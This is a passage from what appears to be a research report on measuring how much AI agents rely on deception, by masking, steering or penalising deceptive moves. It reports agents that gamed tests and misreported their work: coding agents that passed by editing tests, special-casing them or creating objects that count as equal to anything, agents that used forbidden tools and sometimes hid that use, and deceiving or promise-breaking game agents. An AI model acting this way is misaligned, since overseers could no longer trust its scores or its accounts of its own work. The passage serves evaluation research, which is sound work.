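| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.65 | 98.38 |
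| Oracle that minimises violations | 13.1 | 33.78 |

At α = 0.5, the agent deceived far less and lost 14 points. If blending had removed only deception, this loss would suggest that nearly half the agent's score depended on deception. The agent with the artificial conscience lost only 2 points, but it deceived more than the agent at α = 0.5. The fairer comparison is with α = 0.2, where the deception index is slightly below that of the conscience agent. Blending still lowered the score by 10.5 points there, about five times the loss from training with the penalty.

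Part of that gap presumably comes from retraining, since the conscience agent could look for other ways to score while it was learning. Mujtaba and colleagues also ran a control in which they steered the agent towards violations instead of away from them.

| α | Points, steered away from violations | Points, steered towards violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
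| 0.8 | 13.0 | 14.4 |

At α = 0.2, the agent lost about 10 points whichever way the classifier pushed it, so most of the loss came from the blending itself. The classifier makes one choice in five at this setting, even in scenes where nothing on the menu is deceptive. A random-looking choice in such a scene can easily take the agent off a path it had learned leads to points. A mask would not have changed the agent's choices in those scenes.

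Blending also distorts the deception index. The agent steered towards deception at α = 0.2 had an index of 111.47, lower than the unsteered agent's 141.78. It was playing more like a random agent, and random agents deceive less than agents trained on points. The difference between the two columns is a better measure of how many points the violations were worth, and it is small, at 0.1 points for α = 0.2 and 1.4 points for α = 0.8.

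### What the scores leave open

None of these figures measures reliance on deception. The points for the blended agents are averages over agents steered away from different violations, so the 15.6 also covers killing, stealing and so on. The appendix tables don't list separate points for the agent steered only away from deception, but the average limits what those points could be. The standard deviation across the agents is 0.5 and there are at most 15 of them, so none can be more than about 2 points from the average. The deception-steered agent must therefore have lost roughly 12 to 16 points, and the control suggests that blending caused most of that loss.

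The conscience agent is also a poor substitute for an honest one. It still deceived about as often as random play, and it was penalized for much more than deception. It probably gave up the deceptions that earned it least, and the remaining ones could be worth more. Its loss of 2 points could therefore be much smaller than the loss under a full ban.

The oracle uses the true labels to minimise violations and doesn't try to score. Its 13.1 points show what an agent earns when it is indifferent to points, whereas measuring V(A∖D) requires an agent that maximises points without deceiving anyone. The study includes no such agent. Training one would mean applying the exact mask throughout training, and the researchers note that each agent already takes several hours to train on each game.

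The averages also hide large differences between games. For the agent trained on points, the deception index has a standard deviation of 139 across the ten games, almost as large as its mean. Deception may be essential in some games and nearly worthless in others, so an evaluator should report reliance for each game as well as the average.

Outside the benchmark, nobody will have labelled the menu, so the mask will have to rely on a classifier. Mujtaba and colleagues report that their deception classifier caught 85% of deceptive choices. Its accuracy and F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms, imply that about 4% of all choices were deceptive and that the classifier also flagged about 9% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 choices, the mask would delete 36 deceptive ones, miss 6 and delete 88 honest ones. Missing deceptive moves (leakage) makes reliance look too low, while deleting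 honest moves (over-removal) makes it look too high. These errors may not cancel out, because the six missed moves could include the agent's most profitable lie.

An evaluator cannot replace a mask with an instruction to be honest. LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model, played the same games with and without instructions that included not lying. Its deception index was 107.99 with the instructions and 107.40 without them. The model scored barely more points than random play, so the result is weak evidence of how stronger models would respond, but it shows why an evaluator has to check that the deception has stopped.

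### Removing influence or removing deceptive policies

A list of forbidden moves doesn't work in the war game described earlier, because defending is honest for a strong signaller but deceptive for a weak one. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses this game to compare two ways of training an honest signaller.

Path-specific objectives train an agent as if it could not influence the other party. In the war game, the signaller's move has no effect on the opponent's decision during training. The signaller can then gain only by choosing the move that suits its type, which earns it a point, so it learns the best honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

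Shielding checks whole policies for deception. It starts with a policy known to be honest. Whenever training finds a policy that scores better, a program tests it in every possible situation against Ward and colleagues' three conditions for deception. If the policy deceives in any situation, the shield rejects it. Otherwise, it becomes the policy that later ones must outscore. Shielding also finds the best honest policy in the war game, because it lets a signaller defend only when strong.

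The methods give different results in a second game. A reporter sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a report to a bettor, who tries to guess the number. The reporter usually gains when the bettor is right, but one time in ten it would gain more if the bettor chose the next number up, with 0 following 2. The honest policy is to report the true number every time. The deceptive policy is to report the next number up in those cases and the true number otherwise. Under either policy, the bettor does best to follow the report, since it is right at least nine times out of ten.

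With path-specific objectives, the reporter learns nothing. It can gain only through the bettor's decision, and the training removes all influence over that decision, so every report looks equally good. Sahbane and colleagues found that shielding again reached the best honest policy because it rejected only the false reports.

An example with invented payoffs shows how much this could distort a measurement. Suppose the reporter gets 1 point when the bettor is right and 2 points when the bettor makes the mistake the reporter wants. The deceptive policy then averages 1.1 points and the honest policy 1.0, so reliance on deception is 0.1. A reporter that has learned nothing and sends random numbers averages 0.4 points. An evaluator who took that as the honest score would put reliance at 0.7, seven times the true value. This is an extreme form of over-removal, because honest and deceptive reports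 influence the bettor in the same way and the training blocks both.

Shielding comes closest to the re-optimised removal that the reliance formula requires, because it searches for the best policy that deceives nobody. But Sahbane and colleagues tested it only in these two single-round games, where the target's policy was fixed. The war game has two situations to check and the reporting game has six. Checking every situation may be impossible in a long game, and checking only a sample could miss a rare lie. The method also needs an honest policy to start from, and the researchers don't know whether it would reliably find good honest policies in harder games.

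### Forbidden tools

A language-model agent often has a fixed menu of tools, even though it writes free text when it uses them. The evaluator can remove a tool simply by deleting it from the menu. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had useful tools they were not allowed to use.

In the question-answering task, SearchQA, agents could search the web or call a tool named Insider Lookup, which returned the correct answer. Its documentation reserved it for analysts and internal reviewers. In the shopping task, WebShop, one forbidden tool recommended the best product on the screen, and another searched an internal database. The reward depended only on the final answer or purchase, so there was no penalty for using a forbidden tool.

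The researchers first trained three small models on this reward, then retrained them with a penalty for deception. A monitor model read the full record of the agent's actions and flagged deception. Another model checked each flag, and the agent lost reward if the flag was confirmed. The monitor kept learning too, so that the agent couldn't settle on a trick that the monitor always missed.

The table shows compliant success, the percentage of attempts in which the agent succeeded without using a forbidden tool.

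| Model and task | Before training | Trained on outcome | Retrained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, SearchQA | 15.8 | 0.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, SearchQA | 27.6 | 0.0 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SearchQA | 33.2 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, WebShop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 0.0 | 1.6 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.9 |

After training on the outcome, all three models used Insider Lookup on at least 99.7% of questions, so almost none of their correct answers could count as compliant. The zeros in the middle column therefore do not mean that the agents were unable to succeed honestly. After the penalised retraining, the models used Insider Lookup on almost no questions, and Qwen3-8B still answered 47.4% correctly.

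These results give an upper bound on how much the agents relied on the forbidden tools. Qwen3-8B answered 47.4% of questions correctly without the lookup, so the lookup could have added at most 52.6 points. In WebShop, its reliance on forbidden tools was at most 14.1 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Before the retraining, the agent used forbidden tools more than once per shopping trip on average, yet it could do most of the shopping without them.

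The ceiling is a reliable estimate only if the honest policy used to measure it is good. Li and colleagues also tried training the models to monitor their own reasoning. With this method, Gemma-3-4B stopped using the lookup completely, but its success rate on SearchQA was 0% instead of 38.2%. From this run alone, an evaluator might have concluded that the model couldn't answer any questions honestly. The tables don't include a run with the tools simply deleted, which would have been a useful check.

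An agent can also use a forbidden tool without deceiving anyone. Each answer in SearchQA had to state its source, and the outcome-trained Qwen3-8B hid its use of the lookup on only 5.2% of questions, while Gemma-3-4B did so on 14.6%. The rest of the time, the agents broke a rule without hiding it in the source statement. Removing the lookup therefore measures how much they relied on breaking the rule. Hiding the lookup did not increase their reward during outcome training, because the reward did not depend on the source statement. Forcing them to state their sources truthfully, with the lookup still available, should therefore not have changed their success rate.

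### Leaked answers and visible tests

Deleting a tool removes its honest uses along with its dishonest ones. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents that come across the answers to test questions while searching the web. Finding an answer this way need not involve deception, but it raises the same measurement problem, because the score no longer measures whether the agent could work out the answer itself.

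In one test, Wang and colleagues gave an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The agent answered 37 correctly (24.83%) with web search and 23 (15.44%) without it, or 14 fewer. But Wang and colleagues detected a page containing the answer for only three of the 149 questions. Leaked answers could explain about three of the 14 lost answers, and perhaps a few more if the detector missed some. The agent lost the others mainly because it could no longer do honest research.

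In another test, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from a medical exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it evidently didn't need the leaked answers most of the time.

The researchers recommend giving agents a closed collection of documents to search that excludes the test answers. Agents could still do research but couldn't look up the answers. Filtering web addresses is cruder, because leaked answers also turn up on forums and educational sites that a filter may not list, and blocking a whole site such as GitHub would remove pages with honest uses.

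Researchers can use programming tests to compare a coarse removal of moves with a finer one. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents a written specification and tests that contradicted it, and told them to follow the specification. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests, so an honest agent would score zero and the whole pass rate measures reliance on cheating. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks.

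When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. Scores on the original, solvable tasks also fell, because honest programmers learn from reading tests too. Those scores recovered when agents could read the tests but not change them. But an agent could still cheat by writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or by creating an object that counted as equal to anything.

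The effect of the read-only rule depends on which of these methods an agent uses. The Claude models in the study did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests, and the rule worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their successful cheats, so they had other ways to cheat when they could no longer edit the tests.

Zhong and colleagues also tried adding a move, which let agents stop and flag a task for human attention when they found an error in it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The cheating moves were still available, so the experiment shows how willing the agents were to cheat when they had an honest alternative. A similar option would help in the MACHIAVELLI scenes where every choice involves a violation. The evaluator would have to offer it both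 with and without the mask, because otherwise the comparison would also include the effect of the new option.

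## What happens when the other side responds to the removal

In a fixed environment, being able to lie never hurts an agent that chooses well. Once other people can respond, an agent may earn less because it is able to lie, even if it never does.

The result of a removal depends on whether the other parties know about it. In a secret removal, the evaluator blocks the deceptive moves without telling the other parties. In an announced removal, they know about the block and can change their behaviour.

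### A seller that buyers may not believe

Suppose a seller has an item that is good half the time, and only the seller knows whether it is good. A good item is worth 10 to the buyer and a bad one is worth 0. The price is 6, and an unsold item is worth nothing to the seller. The item is worth 5 to the buyer on average, so a buyer who learns nothing about it won't pay 6.

A trusting buyer believes whatever the seller says. A seller that can lie calls every item good, sells every time and earns 6, while one that can't lie sells only the good half and earns 3 on average. The ability to lie is therefore worth 6 − 3 = 3.

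A sceptical buyer expects the seller to call every item good, so the claim carries no information. The buyer refuses to buy, and the seller earns 0. If an evaluator secretly prevents the seller from lying, the seller calls only the good items good, but the buyer doesn't know this and still refuses. The seller earns 0 either way, so the ability to lie is worth 0 − 0 = 0.

If the sceptical buyer knows that the seller can no longer lie, it believes the seller when told an item is good. The buyer then pays 6 for every good item, and the seller earns 3 on average, compared with 0 when it could lie. The ability to lie is now worth 0 − 3 = −3 to the seller.

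| Buyer | Seller can lie | Seller can't lie | Value of being able to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Sceptical, unaware of the removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sceptical, aware of the removal | 0 | 3 | −3 |

A seller facing sceptical buyers would therefore pay up to 3 per item for them to know that it cannot lie. The middle row shows that being honest is not enough. The buyer also gains from the announcement, because half the time it gets an item worth 10 for 6.

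Most markets contain both kinds of buyer. If a share g of buyers is trusting, a seller that can lie earns 6g, because only the trusting ones buy. It earns 3g after a secret removal and 3 after an announced one. The ability to lie is therefore worth 3g when measured by secret removal and 6g − 3 when measured by announced removal. With three trusting buyers in four, these values are 2.25 and 1.5. With one in four, they are 0.75 and −1.5, so the ability to lie helps the seller by the first measure but hurts it by the second.

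In the laboratory markets of *Cheap Talk, Fraud, and Adverse Selection in Financial Markets* (Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, 1999), sellers who knew the quality of their assets traded with buyers who knew only how quality was distributed. When sellers could claim anything, they frequently exaggerated, and buyers were often too trusting and overpaid. Under an antifraud rule, sellers could still list several possible qualities, but the list had to include the true one. The rule ended the transfer of wealth from buyers to sellers and made the market more efficient.

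### Why bluffs pay in poker

A poker player who is known to be honest is at a disadvantage. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, analyses a game with a single bet. Each player has put 1 into the pot. The bettor has a strong or a weak hand with equal chance, and only the bettor knows which. The opponent's hand ranks between the two. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand wins the pot, or bet 2. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 2, in which case the better hand wins everything.

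Each payoff is what the bettor takes from the pot minus its own bet, ignoring the 1 it paid at the start. The bettor always bets with a strong hand, which yields 2 if the opponent folds and 4 if the opponent calls. Checking with a weak hand yields 0. Bluffing, which means betting with a weak hand, yields 2 if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls. The results below are averages over strong and weak hands.

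| Bettor's policy | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bet only strong hands | 1 | 2 |
| Bet every hand | 2 | 1 |

Neither side can safely stick to one policy. An opponent who always folds invites bluffs, and a bettor who always bluffs invites calls. In equilibrium, each player mixes its moves so that the other gains nothing by switching:

- The opponent calls half the time. A bluff then wins 2 half the time and loses 2 half the time, for an average of 0, the same as checking.
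- The bettor bluffs with half its weak hands. A caller risks 2 to win 4, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. Since the bettor bets all its strong hands, bluffing half the weak ones produces that ratio.
- Strong hands take 2 or 4 equally often, for an average of 3. Weak hands average 0, so the bettor takes 1.5 per hand overall.

Suppose an evaluator secretly removes the bluffs. The bettor now checks its weak hands and still earns 0 from them. The opponent still calls half the bets, so the bettor still earns 3 from strong hands and its average stays at 1.5. If the evaluator announces the removal, the opponent knows that every bet means a strong hand and always folds. The bettor then earns only 2 from strong hands, and its average falls to 1.0.

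Bluffing is profitable because it gets strong hands called. Strong hands win 3 instead of 2 because the opponent can't be sure they are strong. The bluffed hands themselves earn nothing on average, so someone who looked only at them might conclude that bluffing was useless.

When an agent mixes an honest and a deceptive move in equilibrium, both must have the same expected payoff against the opponent's current policy, or the agent would drop the worse one. Secretly removing the deceptive move therefore doesn't change the agent's expected payoff, in this example or in any other such equilibrium, however much the agent gains from opponents knowing that it might deceive them.

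The announcement has opposite effects in the two examples because poker is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's equilibrium result is the most it can guarantee against any opponent. Taking moves away can't raise that guarantee, so an announced removal can never help the agent. But the seller and the buyer both gain when a good item changes hands, and the buyer's doubts prevent the sale.

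### Cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion

Economists model such situations as games between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who acts on what the sender says. The models differ in whether the sender can lie and whether it can commit in advance to a way of reporting.

In cheap talk, lying carries no penalty and the receiver can't check what the sender says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that, under standard assumptions, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the true value. Suppose a repair job takes between 0 and 10 hours, with every length equally likely, and only the repairer knows the length. The client wants to set aside exactly the time the job takes, and the repairer wants the client to set aside one hour more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the time set aside and the time it wanted.

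If the client believed exact figures, the repairer would add an hour to each one, so the client can't rely on them. The most informative equilibrium has two messages. The repairer says "short" for jobs under 3 hours and "long" for the rest, and the client sets aside 1.5 or 6.5 hours, the average for each group. For a 3-hour job, the repairer wants the client to set aside 4 hours, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. It therefore prefers 1.5 hours for shorter jobs and 6.5 for longer ones, so it has no reason to misreport.

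The repairer never says anything false here, so an evaluator who counted lies would find none. Yet its ability to lie raises its average loss to about 4.1, compared with 1 if the client knew the exact length. Secretly removing that ability would change nothing, and only an announced removal would let the repairer give exact figures that the client believed.

How much cheap talk can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk*, full honesty can be an equilibrium when interests coincide, but in a zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as they would get if the messages conveyed nothing useful. A poker bet can still convey information in a zero-sum game because it puts money at risk.

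In disclosure games, the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces this approach to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). Removing an agent's ability to fabricate but not its ability to omit, and telling the other side, creates the same situation. The theory predicts that the agent will then gain nothing by omitting information.

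To see why, suppose items are worth 4, 6, 8 or 10 with equal chance, and buyers pay whatever they expect an item to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average of 7, so sellers with items worth 8 or 10 would prove their quality. Buyers would then pay silent sellers only 5, the average of 4 and 6, so sellers with items worth 6 would prove their quality too. In the end, only sellers with items worth 4 stay silent, and buyers treat silence as proof of that value. This process, called unravelling, requires buyers to know that sellers can't lie and to draw the right conclusion from silence.

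A sender may do better still if it can publicly commit to a reporting rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the full outcome. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

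The seller could do the same with a public inspection that passes every good item and two-thirds of the bad ones. Of the items that pass, 60% are good, so they are worth 6 on average, just enough for the buyer to pay the price. Five items in six pass, so the seller earns 5 on average, compared with 3 when buyers know it can't lie and 0 when sceptical buyers know it can. The buyer believes nothing false, because they know that a passed item has a 60% chance of being good.

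Some bad items pass this inspection while identical ones fail. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, show that such uneven treatment is typical. When there are finitely many actions and states, the sender generically gains nothing from commitment if and only if the sender's best rule treats identical cases alike. They conclude that a school that benefits from committing to a grading policy must prefer to grade unfairly.

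In a fixed environment, leakage makes reliance look smaller, but when the buyer responds to the mask, a tiny change in the mask can move the result by 5 points. Suppose an evaluator tells the buyer that its mask blocks only one lie in three. The seller calls every item good, and the claim gets through for all the good items and two-thirds of the bad ones. The buyer faces the same odds as with the inspection and buys, so the seller earns 5, compared with 3 under a perfect mask. If the mask blocked slightly fewer lies, the buyer would refuse and the seller would earn 0.

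The other side may also doubt the announcement, and its response changes at a similar threshold. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study senders whose commitment may fail. In one example, a central bank issues its official report, but with some probability the political leader chooses the message instead. In the seller example, the buyer buys if they think there is at least a one-in-three chance that the mask works, and otherwise refuses. An announcement can therefore work without being fully believed, but an unconvincing one may have no effect.

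### A laboratory test of the ability to lie

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested these theories with 384 students. In each round, a computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The sender saw the ball's colour and could send a red, blue or blank message, and the receiver then guessed the colour. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

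Senders could send any message under one rule. Under the other, the software blocked red messages about blue balls and blue messages about red balls, and both sides knew this. The second rule amounted to an announced mask on fabrication, but senders could still omit information by sending the blank message.

The researchers also varied how far senders could commit to a plan. Before seeing the ball, the sender chose a reporting plan that the receiver could see. After seeing the ball, the sender could privately revise the plan. The final message followed the public plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. Each student played 25 rounds with changing partners, under one rule and one level of commitment. The main analysis uses the last ten rounds, when the students had had time to learn.

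The table shows how much information the senders gave, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would have made. A value of 0 means the messages were useless, and 1 means they revealed the colour.

| Chance that the public plan applies | Can lie, predicted | Can lie, observed | Can't lie, predicted | Can't lie, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
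| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With 20% commitment, the game resembles the seller's. Messages were useless to a rational receiver when senders could lie, but revealed almost everything when they couldn't. In theory, if the sender can lie, the receiver should always guess blue, because two in three balls are blue, and the sender should earn nothing. A sender that can't lie should earn 67 cents a round, because the receiver should guess red whenever the ball is red, so the ability to lie should cost the sender that amount.

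The equilibrium strategies that Fréchette and colleagues derive imply that losing the ability to lie costs the sender about 13 cents a round at 80% commitment and nothing at 100%. At 80%, a sender that can't lie will reveal a red ball whenever it gets the chance to revise. A blank message is then less likely to mean that the ball is red, so it is less persuasive.

Receivers responded to what they knew about the senders. When senders could lie, a red message backed by a favourable public plan raised the chance of a red guess by about 40 percentage points if the plan was certain to apply, but by only 6 points if it applied 20% of the time. Some receivers still trusted too much. In the group where senders could lie and their plans applied only 20% of the time, Fréchette and colleagues' *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* classifies every receiver who departed from the rational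 benchmark as gullible. Lying probably earned those senders something, so being able to lie probably cost them less than the predicted 67 cents.

The results departed most from theory under full commitment, where the ability to lie should not have affected the information sent. The observed figures were 0.34 when senders could lie and 0.77 when they could not. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they could not commit themselves. At 80% commitment, about 30% of the strategies in the group that could lie amounted to sending the red message whatever the ball's color, even in the public plan. A rational receiver ignores such a plan. A statistical model that included these senders and random mistakes on both sides reproduced 70% to 80% of the gap at full commitment.

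Fréchette and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jin, Luca and Martin in which senders also withheld more than the theory predicts, because receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing. Withholding information may therefore still benefit an agent after an announced ban on fabrication. An evaluator has to measure how an AI agent and its counterparts respond, rather than assume they will reach the theoretical equilibrium.

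### What the evaluator has to specify

Secret removal estimates what would happen if a single company quietly added a lie filter while its suppliers carried on as before. Announced removal is closer to a law or a trusted certificate, where everyone knows the agent can't lie. A report that gives only one number should state which situation it describes.

To announce the removal, the evaluator has to tell the other side during the experiment, not just mention it in the write-up. In a simulation like Vending-Bench, the evaluator could add a line to the suppliers' instructions stating that the buyer's price quotes are genuine. The evaluator should then check that the suppliers respond differently to the same quote with and without this line. If they don't, the removal is still secret in practice. The agent also needs to know that others will believe it, because a repairer that expects to be doubted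 has no reason to start giving exact figures.

An announced removal changes both the agent's moves and the other side's beliefs. A fourth version of the experiment can separate these two effects by telling the sceptical buyer that the seller can't lie when it still can.

| | Buyer not told | Buyer told that the seller can't lie |
|---|---|---|
| Seller can lie | 0 | 6 |
| Seller can't lie | 0 | 3 |

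Lying to a buyer who believes the announcement raises the seller's payoff by 3, while being doubted lowers it by 6. These two effects add up to the −3 from the announced removal. The false announcement deceives the buyer, so an evaluator might use it with simulated buyers but not with people.

The result also depends on how many agents lose their deceptive moves. Suppose a third of the sellers in a market can't lie, and buyers know this but can't tell which sellers they are. An item called good then has a 60% chance of being good, which is just high enough for buyers to buy from everyone. Sellers who can lie earn 6 and the others earn 3. Comparing the two groups suggests that the ability to lie is worth 3, but if every seller could lie, buyers would be too sceptical to buy and every seller would earn 0.

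The evaluator must also decide which players may adapt. If the opponents are fixed programs, announcing the removal gives the same result as keeping it secret. If they can learn, they may discover a secret removal on their own. Some opponents also respond to how an agent has treated them, like the Diplomacy agents in the next section that punish broken agreements.

In the poker game, the opponent could notice the missing bluffs fairly quickly. The bettor now bets on 50% of hands instead of 75%. The opponent calls about one hand in four and now always sees a strong hand, whereas a third of the called bets used to be bluffs. Under the old policy, eight called bets in a row would all be strong hands only about 4% of the time, and eight calls take about 32 hands on average. As the opponent learns to fold, the bettor's winnings fall from 1.5 towards 1.0. The evaluator should therefore fix the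 number of hands in advance and report early and late results separately, because an average over the whole run would depend mainly on when the run stopped.

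## Results from negotiation and hidden-role games

Agents in negotiation and hidden-role games have obvious reasons to deceive. In several experiments, researchers changed some aspect of the deception and recorded who won. The change they made determines what the results can show about how much the agents relied on deception.

| What the researchers changed | Setting | What the comparison can show |
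|---|---|---|
| Whether agents can break promises | Diplomacy with contracts | The value of breaking promises, with honest negotiation left intact |
| Whether agents make deceptive moves or statements | Simulated stock market, Among Us | Reliance on deception, if the agent finds a good honest substitute |
| Whether agents can communicate | Diplomacy, a conquest game | The value of all talk, honest and deceptive |
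| Whether agents have permission, advice or a reward for deceiving | Bidding, sustainability, conquest and rescue games | The value of extra deception on top of the usual amount |
| Nothing | Among Us, Diplomacy with humans | Whether deception and winning go together |

The studies from before 2025 used specialised game-playing programs or early language-model systems, so they no longer show what AI agents can do. Their designs are still useful, and the most informative of these experiments dates from 2022.

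### Breaking promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at the same time, and one player's units can support another's, so players gain by agreeing on moves beforehand. The rules don't require them to keep an agreement. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that had learned to play without communicating and let them negotiate contracts for the coming turn.

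A contract in this experiment restricts an agent to a subset R of its available moves, and any move outside R breaks the contract. To make an agent keep a contract, the researchers applied a hard mask, which set the probability of every move outside R to zero and scaled up the rest. In some contracts, the two sides agreed to peace, meaning that neither would enter the other's territory. Others specified exactly what every unit on both sides would do. The agents looked for deals by simulating the next turn under different contracts and favoured those that benefited both sides.

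When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. Those that negotiated only peace won up to 56% more often. The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The others, called Baseline Negotiators, kept theirs and assumed that everyone else would too.

A Simple Deviator agrees to contracts and then plays as if it hadn't. It doesn't look for profitable betrayals, and some of its moves may comply with the contract by chance. It still won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators.

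A Conditional Deviator exploits a partner that keeps to their contract. It simulates the next turn for a range of possible moves, assuming the partner will comply, and picks the move with the best expected result. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators.

These ratios compare deviators with their opponents in the same games, so they don't directly measure how much the deviators rely on breaking promises. Suppose one Conditional Deviator wins three times as often as each of six Baseline Negotiators, and every game has one winner. The deviator then wins a third of its games. If it had to keep its promises, all seven players would be alike and it would win a seventh. Its reliance would be about 19 percentage points, and breaking promises would multiply its wins by 2.3 instead of 3. The ratio is larger because the deviator's extra wins also lower its opponents'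 win rates.

The gain also shrinks as more players break their promises. If six of the seven players are deviators and each still wins three times as often as an honest player, each deviator wins 15.8% of games. A deviator that became honest on its own would win only 5.9%, but if all six became honest together, each would win 14.3%.

### How punishment changes the result

Baseline Negotiators resemble the trusting buyers of the previous section, because they never learn to doubt a promise. Kramár and colleagues also tested two kinds of agent that respond to betrayal. Binary Negotiators refuse to deal with a player for the rest of the game after it breaks a contract with them. Against these agents, Conditional Deviators had a much smaller advantage or none. Sanctioning Agents respond to a betrayal by choosing moves that maximise their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When Sanctioning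 Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents.

Conditional Deviators break a contract whenever they expect even a slight gain, which provokes retaliation early in the game. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and its opponents are too weak to retaliate effectively. From then on, it plays like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tuned the thresholds for both conditions in games against six Sanctioning Agents.

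| Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Extra wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

An advantage of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. The researchers played a little over 40,000 games with each pair of thresholds, so chance alone would typically shift the win rate by nearly 0.2 points. The best deviator they found therefore did hardly better than an honest agent. Breaking promises could add about 19 points against trusting opponents, but it added almost nothing against opponents that punished it.

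The Learned Deviator won more than half the games in which it broke a contract, but it might have won many of them without betraying anyone, because it betrays others only when they are already weak.

Punishment works well in this setting partly because contracts cover a single turn and all players see the moves that follow, so every betrayal is visible. A Vending-Bench supplier that believes an invented quote may never discover the lie, and so never punish it. Kramár and colleagues also found that agents who punish sacrifice a lot when many others break contracts, and that agents who could keep learning might stop punishing or begin to deviate themselves.

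The experiment measures the value of breaking promises, which only partly overlaps with deception. A promise is deceptive if the agent already means to break it when making it, but the Learned Deviator may keep a long run of contracts and then break a later one because the position has changed. The researchers kept the agents' neural networks fixed, so the agents could replan around a contract but couldn't learn new strategies. The comparison therefore falls between frozen-policy and re-optimised removal.

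### Removing fake orders and dishonest speech

In a market, a deceptive order can be a separate move that is easy to delete. Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a simulated market in which a spoofing agent traded with 1,010 others. The agent also ran in an "honest" mode without the manipulative orders.

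Spoofing was profitable, and it hurt the ten high-frequency traders that predicted prices from the list of outstanding orders. Larger fake orders did more harm, up to a limit. The other 1,000 traders relied on their own valuations of the asset rather than the order list, so the spoofer could directly fool only the ten.

The honest mode is a frozen-policy removal, so the difference in profit includes the cost of failing to adapt.

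Removing dishonesty from speech is harder, but researchers have tried it in Among Us, a hidden-role game in which a few impostors kill the other players, called crewmates, while pretending to be crewmates. The crewmates win by completing tasks or voting out the impostors. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers steered two impostors towards honesty by adjusting the internal activity of the language model that played them, Llama-3.3-70B, and left the crewmates unchanged. The impostors' win rate fell from 51% to about 5% with one steering method and about 20% with another.

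Taken at face value, these figures put the impostors' reliance on deception at 46 or 31 points. The researchers attribute the losses to honesty because neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities. But an honest impostor can play well or badly. It could confess, refuse to answer questions, or say only true and harmless things. A model steered towards honesty in general may confess when a more careful honest player would stay silent, in which case 46 points overestimates the reliance on deception.

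The better of the two results gives an upper limit of about 31 points, provided that no lies remained. An evaluator would need to count the deceptive statements left under each method.

The answer also depends on whether silence counts as deception. If the evaluator treats an impostor's silence about its role as deceptive omission, the impostor's only honest option may be to confess, and almost any success it has will depend on deception. If the evaluator allows silence, the impostor has a better honest option, so its measured reliance on deception will be lower.

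### Removing all communication

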